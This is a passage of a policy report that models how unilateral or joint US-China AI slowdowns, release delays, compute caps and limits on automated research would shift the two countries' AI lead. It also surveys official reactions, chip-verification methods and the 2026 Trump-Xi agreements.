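The last row corresponds roughly to the quotas from Lifland and colleagues, who assume that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing power. Even this severe cap leaves a small lead. The loss would grow gradually and then level off, provided both countries kept adding chips at the same rate. But the calculation ignores the growing use of AI in AI research, which could make the lost computing power more valuable than in the past.

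### A model of two speeds

A government could instead keep tightening its limits, so that American developers worked below full speed year after year. The following model illustrates what might happen to the gap, using assumed numbers that no study has measured.

Progress is counted in months of full-speed American work, so a gap of six means that American developers at full speed would need six months to cover it. Their actual speed is *s*, and full speed is 1. Chinese developers move at this speed:

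**Chinese speed = a + b × gap**

Here *a* is how fast Chinese developers would advance with no one to follow, and *b* is the extra speed they get from each month of gap. They get more help when they are further behind, because there are more proven methods to adopt and stronger models to learn from.

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.0615. At a gap of 6.5 months, following adds 0.4 to China's own 0.6. Both countries then move at full speed, so the gap stays the same, which roughly matches its history.

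If American developers slowed to 80 per cent of full speed, the gap would at first shrink by 0.2 months a month. Chinese developers would then have less to follow, so they would slow down too. The gap would be about 4.8 months after a year and level off at 3.25 months, with both countries moving at 80 per cent. If China kept full speed, the gap would be 4.1 months after a year and close after 32 months.

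At half speed, American developers would lose the lead after about 26 months, compared with 13 if China kept full speed. The help from following wouldn't save them, because half speed is slower than the 60 per cent that Chinese developers could manage alone. **A lasting slowdown preserves the lead only if *s* stays above *a*.**

The table shows how much the results depend on *a*. In each row, *b* is set to keep the gap at 6.5 months when both countries move at full speed.

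| China's speed without following (*a*) | Gap after a year at 80% American speed | Eventual result at 80% | Gap closes at 50% after | Gap closes if America stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.2 months | Levels off at 4.8 months | Never | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 4.8 months | Levels off at 3.25 months | 26 months | 8 months |
| 0.9 | 4.3 months | Closes after 45 months | 15 months | 7 months |
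| 1 (no help from following) | 4.1 months | Closes after 32 months | 13 months | 6.5 months |

A mild one-year slowdown looks fairly safe in every row. The gap after a year varies by only about a month, and it is still more than four months even if China doesn't slow at all. A permanent slowdown is much riskier, because whether the lead lasts depends on the same uncertain value of *a*.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. That estimate fits the first row, where Chinese developers get three quarters of their speed from following American developers. That share seems too high for companies that have found important methods of their own.

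A different set of assumptions also gives a catch-up time of about a year. Suppose Chinese developers working alone could match full American speed but would be 13 months behind, and that following American developers halves that gap to 6.5 months. They would then need 13 months to catch up if American developers stopped. If American developers instead worked at 80 per cent of full speed, the gap would be 5.3 months after a year and would take 65 months, or more than five years, to close. Under these assumptions, American developers would eventually lose their lead with any permanent slowdown, even a mild one.

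American developers could also speed up again. Lifland and colleagues rely on this as a safeguard if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. But in the model with *a* at 0.6, a gap that had fallen to 3.25 months would recover only to about 5 months after a year back at full speed. The government would therefore have to act while American developers still had some lead.

### Holding finished models back

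A release delay works differently because American developers don't slow down. Suppose they all start holding new models for an extra six months before release, and Chinese developers can learn only from published models. For simplicity, the true gap starts equal to the public one, although American companies already hold some models back. With the same values of *a* and *b*, the gap changes as follows.

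| Months since the delay began | Gap between published models | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 18 | 4.1 months | 10.1 months |
| 30 | 5.4 months | 11.4 months |
| Eventually | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

In the long run, the public gap returns to where it was and the true gap is six months larger, which agrees with ChinaTalk's view that delays might widen the gap. This would take years, though. For the first six months there would be no new American models while Chinese ones kept improving, so politicians would see China almost catch up while the true gap was growing.

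If Chinese developers didn't need American models at all, the public gap would fall to half a month and stay there. The true gap would remain at 6.5 months, since both countries would still work at full speed. A delay therefore threatens sales and reputation more than the true lead, unless the lost income forces American companies to cut their research.

The safety benefit is also narrower, because longer testing helps protect the public from a dangerous model but doesn't stop the company from using that model to build its successor. Lifland and colleagues prefer that the public get a model before its developer uses it to automate research, because society then has more time to respond. Their nine-month rule would probably produce that order.

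### Automated research and theft

The models above assume that China's own speed stays constant, but it could rise if Chinese developers used AI to automate more of their research. ChinaTalk observes that most AI research is software work, and that coding is where Chinese models have drawn most from American ones and come closest to them. If *a* rose from 0.6 to 0.8 while American developers worked at 80 per cent, the gap would fall to about 3 months after a year and then shrink towards zero.

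Automated researchers still need chips to run on and chips for their experiments, so China's chip shortage would limit the gain. But the nine-month rule could accidentally give Chinese developers better tools for automating research than American companies could legally use. The best Chinese models are eight or nine months behind the newest American ones, including those not yet released, so they would be about as good as the models the rule allows. If the gap narrowed any further, they would be better. A government that chose this rule would have to watch Chinese models closely.

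Theft of an unreleased model could undo a slowdown even faster by closing the true gap at once. Long release delays make theft more tempting, because the stolen model would be a year ahead of China's best model instead of six months.

The risk of theft is also a reason not to race. Lifland and colleagues say that American companies are far from secure against a determined government, so China might steal superhuman AI soon after they build it. If companies slowed their capability work and hurried to improve security, the eventual American lead could be larger. But a cap on computing power doesn't guarantee that companies will use the time to improve security.

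### People and customers

A long slowdown might persuade ambitious researchers to leave American companies, though Qian thinks this wouldn't matter much over the period in question. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Salaries at Chinese companies are roughly an eighth of American ones, and a shortage of chips leaves researchers there less free to try ideas. These figures come from a time when American companies were moving at full speed, so they may overstate how many researchers would stay if those companies slowed down.

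China could also lose talent. A Shanghai-based investor cited by Mint warned that talent might go where the computing power is. Without chips, some of China's top engineers might change jobs or leave the country. Tighter export controls would therefore make an American slowdown safer in this respect.

The effect on customers depends on the type of slowdown. Caps on capability research would free chips to serve users. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of chips serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, so the company could handle more than two and a half times as many requests with existing models. It could also cut prices or remove usage limits. Customers who wanted the newest capabilities would be disappointed, but they might find little better elsewhere.

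Release delays would be worse for sales, because American companies would have to compete using older models and wouldn't get any extra chips to serve users. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but says it wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers. Some customers would wait for the next model, and others have security or legal reasons to avoid Chinese services.

Open Chinese models are a greater threat to American market share. An American company can run one on its own servers without sending its data to China. If the best free model were only six weeks behind the best published American one, many customers would have little reason to pay for the American one. American developers could lose influence over which models the world builds on even as their unreleased models pulled further ahead.

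Chinese companies might gain users faster than revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because they give their best models away. More downloads wouldn't directly bring in money for chips. The financial danger for American companies is that cheap open models would reduce what they can charge, and so what they can spend on research.

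### How much lead is enough

Qian doubts that any lead would satisfy the people in Washington who want a bigger one before slowing down. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, yet people keep describing China as catching up or about to win.

She attributes this to six beliefs about China's strengths. Three concern what goes into AI: talent, electricity and data. The others concern how companies sell AI, how many people use Chinese open models and how widely AI spreads through the economy. In her view, people who hold these beliefs tend to mistake government ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and a few examples for the whole industry. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and China is short of chips. If people demand a larger American lead each time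 somebody names another Chinese strength, insisting on getting ahead first can postpone a slowdown forever.

The reaction to Kimi K3 in July fits her description. Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that the United States had been pulling further ahead in previous months, but that after this one release "everyone in the US AI community is a little bit afraid".

Amodei's essay replies that the lead should be "as large as possible" because a larger one gives democracies more room to slow down, which is arithmetically correct. That goal doesn't specify when to begin slowing down, but his rule allows democracies to start now as long as they don't use up the lead they already have.

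The lead American developers need depends on how much they slow down and for how long. A year at 80 per cent of full speed would shorten their lead by at most 2.4 months, even if China kept going at full speed. If they started with a lead of 6.5 months, they would still have about four. Stopping for a full year could shorten the lead by 12 months, so that would require a larger lead or good evidence that China would slow down as well.

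Deciding how much lead to keep in reserve is harder. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. A lead of a few months might matter a great deal in cyberattacks but very little in manufacturing. The United States also needs some reserve in case the lead has been measured wrongly. If the gap were only a couple of weeks, as Ryan Fedasiuk estimated after Kimi K3's release, even a mild slowdown could use it up within three months.

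Leicht expects politicians to act before anyone settles this. He thinks the American lead is already large enough, and AI progress alarming enough, that both Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to limit AI development without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a better method by then, he expects them to use blunt ones, such as shutting down one or two companies or banning the release of new models.

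## If both countries slow down or pause

An agreement between the two governments would answer the main objection to an American slowdown, because Chinese developers would have to slow down too. It wouldn't necessarily preserve the American lead. That would depend on whether the governments limited single training runs, total computing power, new frontier models or the use of AI in AI research.

Suppose the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. Astral Codex Ten uses this round figure and estimates that the advantage equals one to two years of progress. Under the Institute for Progress's assumptions, it equals just under 11 months, or five to six months after accounting for distillation.

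### A cap on the size of training runs

Both governments could forbid training runs above a set number of operations. The European Union already uses such a threshold, though only to impose extra duties. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

Suppose an American company has 1,000,000 chips and a Chinese company has 100,000 of the same kind. Each uses half of its chips to serve users, a quarter for experiments and a quarter for its largest training run. If the governments cap training runs at the size of the Chinese company's largest run, the American company needs only 25,000 chips for its own run and can move the other 225,000 to experiments.

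| Use | Chinese company | American company before the cap | American company under the cap | American advantage under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 25,000 | 250,000 | 25,000 | None |
| Experiments | 25,000 | 250,000 | 475,000 | 19 times |
| Serving users | 50,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 10 times |

The cap removes the American advantage in the largest training run but nearly doubles the advantage in experiments. Chinese models would then be behind mainly because their methods were worse. Epoch AI estimates that catching up on a new method might take about three months, so the lag could fall to roughly three months. But American companies would have more reason to keep their methods secret, since better methods would be their main way to get ahead.

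Chinese chipmaking would keep improving while the cap was in force. If the American advantage in computing power fell from tenfold to fivefold before the cap expired, it would give American companies a lead of about 7.5 months instead of 11. If the advantage stayed at tenfold, China's old lag would probably return once American companies had finished their first larger training runs.

A fixed cap also becomes less effective as developers learn to get more from each operation. Ansari warns that developers can get around thresholds by distilling or fine-tuning models, or by splitting training between places that report separately. The governments would also have to count reinforcement learning, which now uses a large share of American computing power.

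### A cap on total compute

Limiting all the computing power in each country would affect experiments and services as well as large training runs. The exact rule matters a great deal. If the United States started with 1,000 units of computing power and China with 100, they could be in very different positions after three years:

| Rule for both countries | American units | Chinese units | American advantage | Lag from computing power alone |
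|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 100 units | 100 | 100 | None | None |
| No growth | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times | 11 months |
| Growth of 50 per cent a year | 3,375 | 338 | 10 times | 11 months |
| 100 more units a year | 1,300 | 400 | 3.25 times | 5.5 months |

The United States would be very unlikely to accept an equal cap that made American companies switch off nine tenths of their chips. China would dislike a freeze or equal percentage growth, since either would preserve its disadvantage. Letting both countries add the same number of chips each year is a possible compromise, but China would have to double its stock in the first year to use its full allowance.

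Even a freeze could make China more self-reliant. Rented and smuggled chips provide nearly half of its AI computing power, and Chinese companies could replace them with Huawei chips without exceeding the limit. The governments would have to count rented chips by who uses them, because counting by location would miss the quarter of China's computing power that is in other countries.

If factories keep making chips during a freeze and companies store them, the country with the larger store can expand first when the freeze ends. That would probably be the United States, since Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Limiting chip production as well would prevent this, but it would also stop China from building the industry its self-reliance depends on.

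### A stop to new frontier models

The two governments could forbid any model more capable than the best one at the start of the pause. Chinese developers could then keep improving their models until they matched it, which would take between 6.5 months and about a year, the same as if only American developers stopped. A three-month pause would therefore leave at least half of the American lead, and a one-year pause would probably erase it.

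If each country instead had to stop at its own best model, the difference in ability would stay the same. The lag in months would still appear to grow, because Chinese models would remain at a level that American ones had passed 6.5 months before the pause. After a year, the lag would be 18.5 months by Epoch AI's method.

American companies could keep releasing models they had finished before the pause, unless the agreement also covered releases. This could add about two months to the public lead, based on ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models.

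AI capabilities could jump when a pause ends. If companies kept adding chips at the usual rate during a one-year pause, their first training runs afterward could be about four times as large as their last ones before it, and they would make up much of the delay within months. China would benefit only as far as its chip supply had grown, so American companies could soon regain a lead that the pause had erased.

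### A limit on AI-automated research

A narrower agreement would restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed a speed limit on it in an essay of 30 November 2026, as one of five principles for AI legislation.

This limit would mostly stop the gap from growing. Suppose automated research made American developers 50 per cent faster and Chinese developers 20 per cent faster. The American lead would then grow each year by 3.6 months of progress at today's pace. With a strict limit in both countries, the lead would stay the same. American companies would give up more under the limit, because they have better models to do the research and more chips for the experiments, and they would gain more when it ended unless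 China had caught up by then.

Chinese developers also want AI that can improve itself. According to Exame (2026), Zhipu announced on 13 September that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan ($5 billion), 60 per cent of which will go to its next GLM model and to work on a system that can train itself. That month Zhou Bowen and other researchers, including engineers from ByteDance, set out a five-stage path to AI that can improve its own code.

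The limit would barely change China's lag in chips at first, since its factories could keep expanding. It would reduce any help that automated researchers might give to chip designers, but Huawei's more immediate problems are memory and manufacturing.

### Chinese objections

Many Chinese engineers regard calls for a slowdown as the leaders' attempt to keep their lead. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote on 11 September 2026, the day before Amodei's first essay on pacing, that people who already have resources can withstand a pause. He argued that a general pause could shut rising companies out of the frontier before they had a chance to compete.

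Two more complaints followed on 13 September. Lin Junyang, who had left Alibaba by then, objected that Americans were telling Chinese developers to slow down just as they were trying to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why Americans always got to define the game and change its rules. Exame reports all three reactions.

Zhang's objection applies well to a freeze on computing power, which would preserve China's tenfold disadvantage. It is much weaker against a cap on the size of individual training runs, because companies with fewer chips could then match the leaders. A halt to new frontier models could even help Chinese developers catch up, if it allowed them to reach the existing American level.

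*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in Global Times, quotes two experts who questioned American motives. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted on 16 September that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead.

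The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei expected the measures against China in his September essay to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. But Ma's prediction that nobody would slow down looks too sweeping. Amodei and Altman both say their companies slowed internal development in the autumn, and Altman says this was a real competitive disadvantage, though these are the companies' own accounts.

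Chinese experts again argued against a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the government on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Kanchwala. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. That could leave room for an agreement on automated research.

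Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He favoured mandatory incident reports and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which would make it hard to follow Gao's approach and restrict only the dangerous ones. But he didn't join the calls for a slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that he thought self-improvement was already under way but focused on how models behave.

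Chinese opinion was divided over the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Du Lan, a senior vice-president at iFlytek, said nobody could stop or reverse a technology once it had advanced. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued that not developing the technology would be the greatest danger (China Daily (2023)). But several experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported the letter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*.

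Some Chinese scientists still favour going slowly. In February 2026 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed superintelligence in an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)).

### Why Beijing might accept a slowdown

**Fear of an accident** is one possible reason for China to slow down. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The American think tank suspects Beijing worries more about a model rushed out by an American company than about Chinese developers, which Beijing thinks it can control. Premier Li Qiang warned in June of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up with technology, including the risk of losing control of it, according to The Standard's *China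 premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for discussing AI rules. The United States would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and show that any rules would apply equally to American companies. Chinese proposals included joint testing, and possibly joint regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Beijing may therefore be willing to limit particular dangers without limiting general progress.

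A second reason is that a pause would give China's chip industry more time, but a short pause wouldn't help much. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese-made memory to stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, China will probably solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. Beijing would gain much more from a pause that lasted until then.

**Relief from a race it is losing on compute** may matter sooner. Chinese companies could spend less on ever larger training runs and use their scarce chips to spread existing models through the economy. According to Astral Codex Ten, applications are the part of AI that China is most likely to dominate. If both countries stopped building new frontier models, China could still continue AI Plus.

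But China could get some of these benefits without signing an agreement. If American developers slowed down alone, Chinese developers could narrow the gap without accepting limits or inspections. Beijing would therefore have more reason to sign if Washington offered something in return, such as access to chips, or if Chinese leaders feared an accident enough to want binding rules for both countries.

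### American refusals

The Trump administration has rejected a pause, mainly because it expects China to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." House Speaker Mike Johnson said a week later that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

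Trump has gone further by dismissing warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". Before his September meeting with Xi Jinping, he said AI would be a major topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. A Chinese offer to slow down wouldn't resolve this objection, because Trump doubts that the danger justifies any new limits.

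Bessent's objection depends more on what China does. The Center for American Progress says Chinese cooperation could change his mind, but the administration could still refuse. Each government can cite the other's reluctance as a reason not to make the first offer.

The administration is more willing to restrict the release of AI models than their development. The Center for American Progress says the administration has created a secret system that works much like licensing for American frontier models but exempts Chinese open-weight models.

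### How inspectors could check a pause

A training run is harder to detect than a model release because it can take place in a closed building and produce nothing the public uses. To verify a pause, inspectors would have to count chips, check how they are being used, or both. A cap on total compute would require a reliable chip count, and a cap on training runs would also require records of how many operations each job used, including jobs divided between sites. Limits on automated research would be even harder to verify, since inspectors couldn't tell from a chip count whether a person or an AI system planned an experiment.

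Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits and rated their readiness from deployable now to speculative. The least developed methods were among those an international treaty would need most.

**Cloud providers** already record which chips their customers use and for how long, but these records don't cover companies' private data centres. In tests on a cooperative system, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Researchers haven't systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

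**Power use** can help inspectors find large sites. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. At three kilowatts per H100 equivalent, DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would need about 240 megawatts, or 1,600 times as much. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But inspectors can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation, by power use alone, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would get false alarms.

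**Meters built into chips** could provide better evidence by counting operations directly. One proposal would add 10,000 security blocks to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The H100 already has counters, but its makers designed them to find faults, and a determined owner might alter the readings.

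Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China might be making most of its own chips, in which case inspectors would depend on Chinese manufacturers to install the meters.

A separate Chinese chip supply would make even a simple count of chips harder. Inspectors can compare the number of Nvidia chips declared with records from Nvidia, the factories that make the chips and the memory suppliers. For chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes with Chinese memory, most of those records are in China. Each government might also distrust meters designed by the other country. Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips would have good reason not to declare them.

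A small counting error could leave enough undeclared chips for a large training run. If inspectors missed 5 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, the missed chips would be equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. Under the assumptions used for DeepSeek's data centre, these could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 190 days. The owner would still have to hide the chips' power use and keep them working together.

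Ansari argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. As with nuclear inspections, it could be enough for tampering to leave evidence. That standard is more realistic, but inspectors would have to find the evidence early enough for the other country to respond before a secret project had made much progress.

Chip tracking could also serve existing US policy. Astral Codex Ten points out that tags showing where chips are would help monitor a future pause and make smuggling easier to stop. That could make tracking more appealing to American officials who don't want a pause, but less so to Chinese companies that rely on smuggled chips.

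### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At their first meeting, in Beijing on 13–15 May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). An article from Fudan University (2026) says the meeting helped bring AI into a more practical framework for dialogue. US-based specialists were less sure how useful the newly announced consultation channels would be, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

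The September summit in Washington produced more specific commitments. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred term for AI. They also agreed to hold their next exchange by November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Both governments announced that they would create a communication channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

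The channel matches the "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns that the Center for American Progress proposed before the summit. The think tank also wanted the governments to define a genuine security threat and discuss how to pace frontier AI development. In December, Gong was still urging the governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new restrictions on remote access to chips. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). China also promised greater cooperation on AI in its statement, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

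The American account was more specific. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

None of these announced commitments limits the training of AI models, the number of chips or the use of AI in research. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said the military agreement wouldn't affect competition between the two countries and that American developers needed to keep their lead.

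The state of the wider dialogue was unclear in early December. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up AI meeting in Shenzhen, though the presidents' conversation may have counted as the promised November exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
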